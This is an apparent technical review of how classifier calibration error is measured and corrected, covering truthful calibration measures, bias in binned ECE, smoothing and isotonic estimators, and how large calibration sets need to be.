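Haghtalab and colleagues found that existing calibration measures, including the distance from calibration, all had large truthfulness gaps. Proper scores are truthful by definition, but they don't approach zero for a perfect forecaster of coin flips, so they don't measure calibration alone. The researchers instead count each event with probability 1/2 and average the smooth calibration error over the random selections. A strategic forecaster then can't tell which past errors need balancing, and honest reporting is optimal up to a constant factor.

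#### Fixed test sets

A classifier on a fixed test set doesn't see earlier outcomes, so it can't adjust later predictions to offset earlier errors. Misreporting can still lower its expected ECE, because of sampling noise. Hartline and colleagues consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. With 1,000 such cases and ten bins of equal size, an honest forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.04. Reporting 0.5 for every case gives about 0.013, because all the cases share one bin and the noise averages out. Even reporting 0.51 for every case, which is miscalibrated, gives only about 0.015.

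To remove this advantage, Hartline and colleagues change how the errors in each bin are combined. For cases in a bin $B$ with reports $r_i$, labels $y_i$ and true probabilities $p_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-y_i)\Big)^2\Big] = \Big(\sum_{i\in B}(r_i-p_i)\Big)^2 + \sum_{i\in B}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The first term is zero for honest reports. The second is noise, and when the squares are added over all the bins, the total noise is the same however the forecaster distributes the cases. The usual squared version of binned ECE divides each square by the size of its bin, so every extra bin adds noise and a forecaster scores better by using fewer bins. Hartline and colleagues divide by the square of the total number of cases instead. Their measure, the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, is exactly truthful. It splits the scores into two bins at a random point and averages over all possible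 splits.

A truthful calibration measure can still barely distinguish a useless constant forecast from an informative one. In the example with 1,000 cases, the expected value of the truthful measure is 0.00024 for the honest forecaster and 0.00025 for the constant 0.5, so the constant forecast no longer scores better, but the two are nearly tied.

People who tune a model or choose among several by ECE can end up selecting distorted probabilities. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared many versions of one small network on CIFAR-100, all after temperature scaling. The relationship between top-class calibration error and predictive quality reversed when they reduced the number of bins from 2,000 to 5. With their truthful measures, the relationship kept the same direction. The experiment covers only one architecture and one data set,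 but the result fits their theory.

A truthful two-class measure is no longer truthful when applied to the top class, because the forecaster can change which class is on top. With 100 classes, a forecaster can name a class with a 5% chance and report a confidence of 5%. The noise term is then 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for an honest report of a class with a 50% chance. Adding the error rate divided by the number of test cases to the measure removes the incentive to name an unlikely class.

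#### Events that arrive one at a time

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that, when forecasts come in sequence, no exactly truthful measure can also tend to zero for calibrated forecasts and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones. Their introductory example is a run of coin flips followed by an equally long run of events that are certain to happen.

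Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for ten fair coin flips and also forecasts ten events that are certain to happen. If all ten flips come up tails, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024, the honest record contains ten forecasts of 0.5 for events that didn't happen. If the forecaster reports 0.5 for the ten certain events as well, the record looks perfectly calibrated, because half of the twenty events happened. On long enough sequences, any measure that ignores the order of events and separates calibrated from miscalibrated records will favour this misreport. A longer argument covers measures that depend on the order.

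However, the unavoidable gain from lying may be exponentially small. Gokul and colleagues construct almost exactly truthful measures by subtracting an allowance for sampling noise and adding a small multiple of the squared error.

Truthfulness also conflicts with usefulness for decisions. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that no sequential measure can at once be approximately truthful, stay small for a correct forecaster of coin flips, and bound the losses of everyone who acts on the forecasts. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary slightly at random, which keeps them from falling exactly on someone's decision threshold.

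### The case for keeping ECE

ECE is easy to interpret. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the average probability mass by which the model is wrong, so an ECE of 0.05 means the stated probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average.

A low ECE also limits the harm to people who take the probabilities at face value. Suppose a false alarm has loss $\tau$ and a miss has loss $1-\tau$, so the best rule is to act when the probability is at least $\tau$. For a case with score $s$ and true frequency $q$, the score leads to the wrong action only if $\tau$ lies between $s$ and $q$. The extra loss is then $\lvert q-\tau\rvert$, which is at most $\lvert q-s\rvert$, so the average extra loss over all cases is at most the ECE. Rossellini and colleagues (2025) prove this. For any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a bound of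 twice the ECE in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*.

These bounds concern the population ECE, which can't be determined from a test set. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure, ECE or otherwise, can both bound the losses of everyone who acts on the exact probabilities and tend to zero on samples from every calibrated model. But if people round each probability down to a multiple of $1/m$ and act on the rounded value, twice the ECE of the rounded values bounds their losses. With 1,000 test cases, about ten bins balance the rounding error against the noise.

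This justifies binned ECE better than treating it as a rough estimate of population ECE does. In the example with scores of 0.61 and 0.69, someone with a threshold of 0.65 who acts on the exact scores loses 0.05 per case compared with the best use of those scores. Someone who rounds both scores down to 0.6 treats all the cases alike and loses nothing compared with the best use of the rounded value, so the errors that cancel within the bin do no harm. Bairaktari and colleagues also propose a measure with softened bins that needs fewer test cases for the same accuracy.

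Rossellini and colleagues (2025) keep the exact scores but compare only rules that act on higher scores and not on lower ones. Their *cutoff calibration error* is the largest total error over any interval of scores, and the loss relative to the best such rule is at most twice this error. They prove a finite-sample bound on it for isotonic regression and give an example in which Platt scaling fails to control it even with unlimited data.

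### Proper scores on the same cases

The Brier score avoids most of these failures. This table compares a better and a worse forecast from each example. The Brier scores are expected values, summed over the three classes in the tumour example.

| Example | Worse forecast | Better forecast | ECE, worse / better | Brier score, worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.42 for everyone | The three-bin model | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.237 / 0.194 |
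| Cancelling errors | 0.61 and 0.69 | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0 / 0 (binned) | 0.233 / 0.225 |
| Tiny change | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.499 and 0.501 | 0 / 0.499 | 0.250 / 0.249 |
| Other classes | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 / 0 (top class) | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| Rare group | 0.1 for everyone | 0.59 for the group, 0.09 for the rest | 0 / 0 | 0.090 / 0.085 |
| Misreporting | Strategic | Honest | 0 / 0.013 | 0.167 / 0.083 |

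In every row, the Brier score is lower for the better forecast, while ECE is either equal for the two or lower for the worse one. But the Brier score is also an average, so errors on a rare group have little effect on it. Raising the stated risk of 200 patients from 0.1 to 0.59 lowers it by only 0.005, which is easy to miss on a test set of ordinary size.

A proper score such as the Brier score does not show whether probabilities can be taken at face value. A forecaster that correctly gives a fair coin a 0.50 chance of heads has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that predicts 0.80 for events that happen 98% of the time scores 0.052, although its probabilities are off by 18 percentage points. The model gets the better (lower) score because its events are easier to predict, so comparing Brier scores across data sets is a poor way to judge calibration.

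Isolating the calibration part of the Brier score helps, but it requires estimating the true frequency at each predicted probability, which raises the same difficulties as estimating ECE. The result is also in squared units, so a model that is off by 0.05 everywhere has a calibration part of 0.0025. Berta and colleagues prove in *V-ECE* that no fixed proper scoring rule has the average absolute gap as its calibration part, so an analyst who wants the calibration error in percentage points has to estimate ECE itself or let the scoring rule vary with the prediction.

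## Simulations of estimation error in ECE, and the alternatives

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive binned ECE on a finite test set. Suppose a bin holds 100 test cases with a score of 0.5, and each case is positive with probability 0.5. The fraction of positives has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$, and a normal variable lies about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean on average, so the expected gap between the fraction and the score is about 0.04. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so a surplus of positives in one bin can't offset a shortage in another.

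If $n$ test cases fall evenly into $B$ bins, each bin has $n/B$ cases and the expected ECE is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n/B}} = 0.4\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}.$$

| Test cases | 10 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Every number in this table should be zero. These are upper-end figures because labels are noisiest at a rate of 0.5. The factor of 0.4 falls to 0.31 if the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and to 0.17 if they all lie near 0.95.

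Noise inflates the measured gap much less when the model is miscalibrated. In a bin of 100 cases with a positive rate near 0.5, a true gap of 0.05 gives an expected measured gap of 0.058, and a true gap of 0.10 gives 0.101. Once the true gap is well above the noise, the noise is about as likely to lower the measured gap as to raise it. This uneven inflation shrinks the measured difference between models. Two models with true gaps of 0 and 0.05 in every such bin would have expected ECEs of 0.040 and 0.058.

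Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but more errors then cancel inside each bin, which lowers ECE. A binned ECE can therefore be too high or too low.

### Simulated models with a known calibration error

The true calibration curve of a real model is unknown, so the error in its measured ECE is unknown too. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, first circulated in 2020, therefore used simulated models. They took the published outputs of ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of top-class confidence and another to the accuracy at each confidence level. The two curves define an artificial model whose true calibration error can be computed by integration. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from this model, measured the calibration error on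 each, and compared the average with the true value. They measured calibration error as the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, not the average absolute gap.

With the usual 15 equal-width bins, the bias was largest when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. For such a model, the measured calibration error could be off by 2 percentage points even with 5,000 test cases. With 200 test cases, a measured error of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed.

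Bins with equal numbers of cases (equal-mass bins) consistently had less bias than bins of equal width, because image classifiers are usually very confident. The curve fitted to a ResNet-110 network on CIFAR-10 has an average confidence of 98%, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and leave a handful in each of the others, whose averages are mostly noise. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller on ImageNet, where confidence is less skewed.

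Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule for the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. This "sweep" estimate had about 30% less absolute bias on average than the best competing estimate on the realistic simulated models, though not on perfectly calibrated ones.

The bias can also lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues tested which of histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling gave the lowest calibration error for each of the ten classifiers. Binned ECE agreed with their reference for three classifiers, and the sweep estimate agreed for seven. Ten classifiers are a small sample, and the reference was an estimate from smooth curves fitted to real data. The arithmetic behind the bias doesn't depend on the network, so it also applies to newer models.

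A last simulation tested whether a user could detect miscalibration with a 5% rate of false alarms. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 test cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the error had to exceed 10%. Many published improvements from recalibration are smaller than that.

### The best number of bins

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put bounds on both kinds of error. They assume that the true calibration curve never has a slope steeper than some number $L$. With $B$ equal-width bins and $n$ test cases, the expected distance between binned ECE and population ECE is then at most

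$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The first term bounds the miscalibration hidden by averaging within bins, and the second bounds the error from sampling noise. The sum is smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and it then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 test cases, the best choice is about 23 bins, which gives a bound of 0.27. With a million cases, the best choice is about 226 bins and the bound is 0.027, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data.

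The bound is far above the error expected in practice, since noise contributes at most about 0.06 with 23 bins and 1,000 cases. Its rate is more informative. Futami and Fujisawa point out that no method can estimate a curve of limited slope faster than $n^{-1/3}$ in general. Some methods do better when the curve is smoother, but binning doesn't, because replacing each score with the average of its bin already introduces an error of order $1/B$.

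The assumption about the slope can't be checked on a test set. It is false for the twelfth-decimal example, where the true frequency jumps between 0 and 1.

### Computing ECE as fitting a map on the test set

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, prove that binned ECE can be computed by fitting a calibration map to the test cases. The map shifts all the scores in a bin by the same amount, chosen by least squares, and ECE is the average size of the shift. In the three-bin table near the start, the map adds 0.06 to every score in the lowest bin and subtracts 0.05 in the middle bin and 0.20 in the top bin. The average size of these shifts, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is 0.10, which is the ECE.

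This explains the upward bias as ordinary overfitting. The map fits noise in the test labels, which moves it away from the diagonal. Evaluating isotonic regression on its own calibration set involves the same overfitting, but there it makes the calibration error look too small.

It also suggests better ways to measure calibration error. Cross-validation can choose the number of bins by fitting the shifts on some of the test cases and checking them on the rest. Any post-hoc calibration method can also replace the bins. The choice of method involves a compromise, because a flexible family of maps overfits and a rigid one may not contain the true curve.

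Kängsepp and colleagues compared ten such evaluators on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They estimated the true calibration curves for the output of six recalibration methods from a million held-out images, then tested how closely each evaluator matched those curves using only 1,000 to 10,000 test images. A continuous piecewise linear map came closest, with an average error of 0.0063, compared with 0.0092 for isotonic regression and 0.0095 for 15 equal-mass bins.

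On the other two tasks, isotonic regression came ninth of the ten at estimating the size of the calibration error but first at ranking the six recalibration methods. Its rank correlation with the true order was still only 0.55 for single classes and 0.66 for top-class confidence. The reference curves also came from isotonic regression, which may have helped it, although the researchers report only minor differences with other references.

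#### Isotonic regression as the measuring tool

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, had already proposed isotonic regression for this purpose because reliability diagrams are unstable. For one set of 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked drastically different. Their replacement, the CORP diagram, runs PAV on the test cases and plots the fitted value against the original score, so the labels and the order constraint determine the bins.

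The same fit splits the Brier score into three parts. Let $\bar S$ be the Brier score of the original scores, $\bar S_C$ that of the PAV values and $\bar S_R$ that of always forecasting the overall frequency. Then

$$\bar S = \underbrace{(\bar S - \bar S_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(\bar S_R - \bar S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

If the ten-point example were a test set, its Brier score would be miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.1553 = 0.0386 − 0.1333 + 0.2500. In Niamey, the leading European ensemble forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the overall frequency of rain, because its miscalibration (0.066) exceeded its discrimination (0.044). A simple statistical forecast scored 0.206, with a miscalibration of 0.017.

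The split works for any proper score, and no part is ever negative. Noise therefore makes the miscalibration part positive for nearly every calibrated model. To account for this noise, Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a band around the diagonal. They assume that the predicted probabilities are correct, redraw the labels from them many times, refit PAV each time, and shade the range that covers 90% of the fits. A curve inside the band is compatible with perfect calibration.

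Like any isotonic fit, CORP assumes that the true calibration curve never decreases. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, it estimated the curve more accurately than binning did, whether the number of bins was fixed at 5, 10 or 50 or grew with the test set. These simulations suit CORP's assumption because the true curve was always the diagonal.

The isotonic fit converges at the rate $n^{-1/3}$ when the scores are continuous and at $n^{-1/2}$ when the model has only a few distinct outputs. Isotonic recalibration produces a model of the second kind, as long as each new score takes the value of a block. An evaluator can then give every distinct output its own bin, so no errors cancel inside a bin and the only estimation error left is noise. With an interpolated map such as scikit-learn's, this holds only for cases that don't fall between blocks.

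### Checking the map on held-out cases

If the upward bias comes from overfitting, the obvious remedy is to fit the map on some test cases and score it on others. In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues do this with five-fold cross-validation. For two classes, the estimate comes down to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}\big(\hat g(s_i) - s_i\big)\,(y_i - s_i),$$

where $\hat g$ is a recalibration map fitted without case $i$. Where the map says that a score is too low, the formula adds the label minus the score, and where the map says it is too high, it adds the score minus the label.

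If the map gets the direction right for every score, the expected value of the estimate equals the population ECE. Where the direction is wrong, the true gap is subtracted instead of added, so the expected value is never above the population ECE. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. In the bin of 100 cases with a true rate of 0.5, a map fitted on other cases may indicate that the score is too high or too low, but its errors are independent of the noise in the held-out labels, so the estimate averages zero.

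A crude map is often good enough because only the direction of its correction affects the estimate. A map that moves 0.90 to 0.85 when the true frequency is 0.70 gives the same estimate as a perfect one. For squared calibration error, the map also has to get the size of the correction right.

Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 binary classifiers with test sets of about 900 to 10,000 cases. They fitted a separate model to real outcomes and drew new labels from its predictions, so that the true ECE was known. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated absolute ECE on 69 to 98% of the simulated label sets, compared with 13 to 34% for the held-out versions. The default version recovered a median of 84% of the true ECE, but only 37% of the squared error.

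The gain in accuracy for ordinary binary ECE was small, though. The default version of V-ECE was statistically tied with plain ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. Estimators that fit and measure on the same cases were better at ranking the eight models on each binary data set, as isotonic regression was in the CIFAR-5m experiment. With several classes, however, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators for every measure tested. Most of the binary classifiers were nearly calibrated (the median true ECE was 0.012), so the benchmark is less informative about badly miscalibrated models.

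### Removing the noise from squared errors

For squared gaps, the noise can be calculated and subtracted. The squared gap in a bin overstates the true one by the variance of the bin's mean label. A debiased estimate, which Kumar and colleagues took over from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of that variance:

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\bar y_b-\bar s_b)^2-\frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

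If 54 of 100 cases with a score of 0.5 are positive, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0025, so the bin contributes −0.0009. The estimator should produce some negative values, since they balance the positive ones when the model is calibrated.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of test cases needed for a given relative accuracy grows with $\sqrt{B}$ for the debiased estimate and with $B$ for the plain one. The proof assumes a model with $B$ distinct outputs, none of them too rare. For a model with continuous scores, the debiased estimate removes the noise but not the cancellation inside bins. They also propose a heuristic correction for the absolute version of ECE, but it has no guarantee.

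The ranking-based measure that Chatterjee and Barber proposed in September 2026 removes noise by multiplying the errors of neighbouring cases. The two labels are independent, so their noise averages to zero in the product, while any gap between true frequency and score that the cases share contributes its square. The measure's expected value is never above the squared ECE and falls below it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total variation of the gap. If the gap's rises and falls add up to 4, the shortfall with 1,000 cases is at most 0.005.

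In simulations with 100 repetitions each, the average of this measure approached the true squared ECE much faster than binned estimates did as the test set grew, especially when the true curve oscillated. The estimate with ten fixed bins missed the oscillations, and the estimate with one bin per 20 cases stayed too high however large the test set was. Tests on four pretrained sentiment classifiers gave similar results.

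But averages over repetitions don't show how much a single estimate can vary. For a calibrated model with evenly spread scores, the limiting distribution that Chatterjee and Barber derive implies that the ranking measure has a standard deviation of about $0.18/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0058 with 1,000 cases. A model that is off by 0.05 everywhere has a squared ECE of 0.0025, less than half that standard deviation. The debiased estimate with ten bins has a standard deviation of roughly 0.0008 in the same setting. The ranking measure in effect uses bins of two cases, so it can detect fine detail but is much noisier. It seems best suited to large test sets, or to curves suspected of changing quickly.

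#### Why every estimate needs an assumption

For each fixed model and population, the ranking measure converges to the squared ECE as the test set grows. The number of cases needed for an accurate estimate depends on the true calibration curve and has no upper limit. Convergence is therefore compatible with the impossibility result in the previous section, which shows that for any estimator and any test set size, some distribution makes the estimate inaccurate. In statistical terms, no estimator of squared ECE is *uniformly* consistent without assumptions.

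An analyst with 5,000 test cases therefore can't say how accurate an ECE is without assuming something about the calibration curve. Futami and Fujisawa assume that its slope is limited, Chatterjee and Barber assume that its total variation is limited, and Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that it never falls. These assumptions are all plausible for ordinary classifiers, but no test set can confirm any of them.

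### Smoothing in place of bins

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) measures something close to the distance from calibration instead of estimating ECE. It replaces each case's error (label minus score) with a bell curve centred on the score and scaled by the error, averages the curves, and integrates the absolute value of the average. Errors of opposite sign at nearby scores cancel, and the width $\sigma$ of the bell curves determines which scores count as nearby.

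The width is chosen so that the measure equals the width. Exactly one width satisfies this, because increasing the width never increases the measure, and a simple search finds it. Badly miscalibrated models therefore get more smoothing than nearly calibrated ones. For the earlier model with scores of 0.499 and 0.501, the measure at width $\sigma$ is about $0.0004/\sigma$, which equals $\sigma$ at 0.02. This value is much nearer to the model's distance from calibration (0.001) than to its ECE (0.499), but still 20 times that distance.

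On the whole population, smooth ECE is zero for a perfectly calibrated model and never exceeds the ECE. On a finite test set, it is still positive for a calibrated model because noise doesn't cancel completely. Smooth ECE and binned ECE measure different quantities, so a smooth ECE from one paper is not comparable with a binned ECE from another.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* distinguishes this measure from two others with confusingly similar names: an older measure, also called smooth ECE, that smooths the labels with a fixed width of 0.01, and the smooth calibration error, which uses restricted weights.

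Smoothed diagrams also don't show how well the scores separate the classes. In plots from *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), this makes histogram binning and isotonic regression hard to compare, because the two methods differ partly in how much they coarsen the scores.

### What a reported ECE has to state

An ECE of 0.025 means little unless the reader knows which quantity it estimates. It may use absolute or squared gaps, and it may assess the probability of the positive class, of every class or of the top class only. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists overlapping names, so the formula is worth giving too. Anyone reporting a binned estimate should give the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal mass, and any correction for bias. They should also say that the test cases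 were not used to train the model or fit the calibration map.

The size of the test set affects ECE as much as the bins do, so the most useful number to report with an ECE is the one a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test. This baseline is the average ECE over many simulated test sets that keep the scores and redraw each label as 1 with probability equal to its score. With 15 equal-mass bins and 2,000 cases with evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.027, so an ECE of 0.025 is no evidence of miscalibration. With 20,000 cases, the calibrated model would average about 0.009, and the same 0.025 would be strong evidence.

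A paper that compares two recalibration methods should evaluate both on the same test cases with the same ECE estimator, and should give a confidence interval for the difference, for example by resampling the test cases. It should also report the Brier score or log loss, since a method can lower its ECE by merging scores.

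## Experiments that vary the size and source of the calibration set

Correcting calibration error accurately requires enough calibration examples, just as measuring it accurately requires enough test cases. Isotonic regression is much more sensitive to the size of the calibration set than Platt scaling. Platt scaling estimates two parameters, so its curve changes little from one calibration set to the next, but the curve may have the wrong shape, and more data won't fix that. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing shape, but it also fits the noise in the labels.

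Suppose the three highest-scored calibration examples each have a 0.8 probability of being positive. All three are positive 51% of the time ($0.8^3$), and isotonic regression then gives them a probability of 1.0. The highest-scored example gets 1.0 whenever it is positive, which is 80% of the time. Platt scaling uses the whole calibration set to estimate its slope, so three labels that happen to be positive barely change it.

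A rough calculation suggests how much data isotonic regression should need to outperform Platt scaling. If labels have variance $v$, the mean of $m$ labels has variance $v/m$. A map with $k$ equal blocks fitted to $n$ examples therefore has an average squared error of about $kv/n$, and a two-parameter curve of the right shape has an error of about $2v/n$. The table assumes $v = 0.2$ and an isotonic fit with $n^{1/3}$ blocks.

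| Calibration examples | Two parameters, right shape | Two parameters, shape off by 0.05 | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0065 | 0.0093 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0029 | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |

Isotonic regression becomes more accurate than the two-parameter curve at about 450 calibration examples if the curve is off by 0.05, at about 2,600 if it is off by 0.03, and never if the curve has the right shape. These sample sizes are slightly too low because they ignore the error from approximating a slope with steps.

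### The learning curves behind the rule of 1,000 examples

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana looked for the calibration set size at which isotonic regression overtakes Platt scaling in a paper on boosting first presented in 2005. They repeatedly doubled the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases, ran ten trials on each of eight two-class problems, and plotted the average squared error of boosted trees. Both methods reduced the error even with very small sets, and Platt scaling was better below about 2,000 cases. Platt scaling suits boosted trees because it fits an S-shaped curve, and boosting gives the true calibration curve that shape by pushing scores away from 0 and 1.

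Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, ran the same kind of experiment with nine learning methods and found a lower crossover point. Platt scaling was better for all nine when the calibration set had fewer than "about 200-1000 cases", and isotonic regression was always at least as good from 1,000 cases on. With large calibration sets, the two were almost indistinguishable for boosted trees and support vector machines. Both papers tested boosted trees on the same eight problems, so the gap between 1,000 and 2,000 mostly reflects how hard it is to tell where two nearly identical curves cross.

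The type of model mattered more than the exact threshold. Isotonic regression outperformed sigmoid calibration for naive Bayes because naive Bayes scores cluster near 0 and 1, and a sigmoid doesn't fit that pattern. Neural networks, bagged trees and logistic regression were already well calibrated, and recalibrating them with a small calibration set made them worse.

The scikit-learn documentation advises against isotonic calibration with far fewer than 1,000 examples ("<<1000") because the method tends to overfit. The user guide cites the 2005 work, so the figure probably comes from these learning curves. People often repeat the rule as a minimum of 1,000, which is stricter than the documentation's advice.

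The rule is based on an average over eight problems in which between 3% and 53% of cases were positive. At 3%, a calibration set of 1,000 cases has only about 30 positives.

### Simulations with known true probabilities

When positives are very rare, analysts often train on all the positives and a random fraction $\pi_0$ of the negatives. This is called undersampling, and it makes the model's probabilities too high. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, start from the exact relationship between the true probability $p$ and the probability $\gamma$ that a perfect model would learn from the undersampled data:

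$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log \pi_0 + \log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Platt scaling on the log-odds of the model's output can learn this shift exactly. Many people apply Platt scaling to the probability itself, which can't represent the shift because the log-odds of $p$ are not a linear function of $\gamma$. Platt scaling on the probability is right for a model that squeezes its scores toward 0.5 along a sigmoid.

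Phelps and colleagues simulated data with known true probabilities and fitted several calibration maps to 100,000 and to 1,000,000 cases. This table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, when 2.08% of cases are positive. The "smooth curve" is a logistic generalized additive model, which replaces the straight line in Platt scaling with a flexible curve.

| Map | Perfect model, 100,000 | Perfect model, 1,000,000 | Overconfident model, 100,000 | Overconfident model, 1,000,000 |
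|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Smooth curve on log-odds | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ten times as much data barely improves a parametric curve with the wrong shape, but it cuts the error of isotonic regression by almost two thirds. The isotonic results are the same for both models because the fit depends only on the order of the scores. With the perfect model and 100,000 cases, isotonic regression is still worse than the badly specified version of Platt scaling, so 1,000 cases is far from a safe minimum when positives are rare.

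The number of positives predicts the isotonic error better than the number of cases does. The error is 20% of the average probability with 100,000 cases at a 2.08% positive rate, and 19% with 1,000,000 cases at a 0.22% rate. Both sets have about 2,100 positives. The error is 37% with 220 positives and 6% with 11,000. When examples are not independent, as with neighbouring voxels in one scan, the number of positives overstates the effective sample size.

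These errors hardly affect the Brier score. In the first column of the table, the isotonic fit scores 0.02026 and the true probabilities score 0.02024. Someone comparing the two on a real test set would probably judge them equally good, although the typical error is a fifth of the average probability.

Aavola's (2025) University of Tartu master's thesis, *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification*, examined where calibration methods make errors. It drew labels 100 times from each of five known calibration curves: a gentle S, a steep jump, one with three plateaus and two irregular staircases. Logistic and beta calibration gave stable results but were systematically wrong where their formulas didn't match the curve. Isotonic regression had some of the smallest average errors of the five methods, within about 0.03 everywhere. On the steep curve, its estimates were slightly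 too high just before the jump and slightly too low just after, as expected when a block averages across the jump. Every run used 10,000 examples, so the results support using isotonic regression with large calibration sets but don't show how it performs with small ones.

*Random Forest Calibration* varied the size of the calibration set from 2% to 100% of the training set, using synthetic data. Simple parametric methods needed only a small part of the calibration data to reach a stable error, while isotonic regression needed much more. Even with a calibration set as large as the training set, no method got the true calibration error as low as that of a well-tuned random forest.

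### Tens of labels on very rare classes

One result seems to contradict the rule of 1,000. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) found that isotonic regression beat Platt scaling with only tens of labels, on classes that made up at most 0.1% of the data. They wanted to estimate a classifier's F1 score from few labels. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positives that the model flags. Their algorithm labels ten cases, fits a calibration map, uses the map to choose which cases to label next, and repeats with a batch twice as large.

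Poms and colleagues' calibration set differs from an ordinary one mainly in how they chose the cases to label. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images of each class among 50,000, so 100 random labels would include 0.1 positives on average, too few for any method to fit a curve. They used importance sampling, which labels the most informative cases more often and corrects for this with weights. They also restricted the first rounds to the highest-scored cases, where most positives are. Choosing cases by score doesn't change the frequency of positives at a given score, so the true calibration curve stays the same, whereas undersampling changes the curve because it chooses cases by label.

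In the first few rounds they also averaged their isotonic fit with a starting curve, fitted to the model's own predicted labels, and they rescaled the output so that it never reached 0 or 1. These two changes remove much of the overfitting that the rule of thumb is meant to prevent.

Poms and colleagues attribute the result to severe class imbalance and the tiny number of labels. They don't say whether they applied Platt scaling to probabilities or to log-odds, a choice that made a large difference in simulations by Phelps and colleagues. When positives were rare, Platt scaling on probabilities severely underestimated the probabilities of the cases most likely to be positive, which are the cases that decide F1.

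Importance sampling can't be the whole explanation, because isotonic regression also did better than Platt scaling when the images to label were chosen at random. Neither method helped with fewer than 100 labels, but over the full range of label counts, isotonic regression gave a better estimate than no calibration, while Platt scaling did not. All these comparisons measure the error in the F1 estimate, and a calibration map can be good enough for choosing which images to label but still give poor probabilities.

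### Small calibration sets in experiments from 2026

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the confidence of five open language models on mathematical word problems. The score was the model's average probability for the tokens of its final answer, and the label was whether the answer was correct. They varied the calibration set for Llama-3.1-8B and found that 50 examples were enough to reduce the ECE substantially.

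On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, an isotonic fit on the full calibration set of 7,473 questions reduced Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.056. This is weaker evidence for isotonic regression than it looks. Llama answered 82% of the questions correctly with an average score of about 0.99, so most of its original ECE came from scores that were too high on average. Measuring accuracy on 50 random questions and assigning that probability to every answer would give an ECE of only about 0.04 on average. Fifty examples are therefore enough to correct the average score, but the ECE doesn't show whether they are enough to fit a curve.

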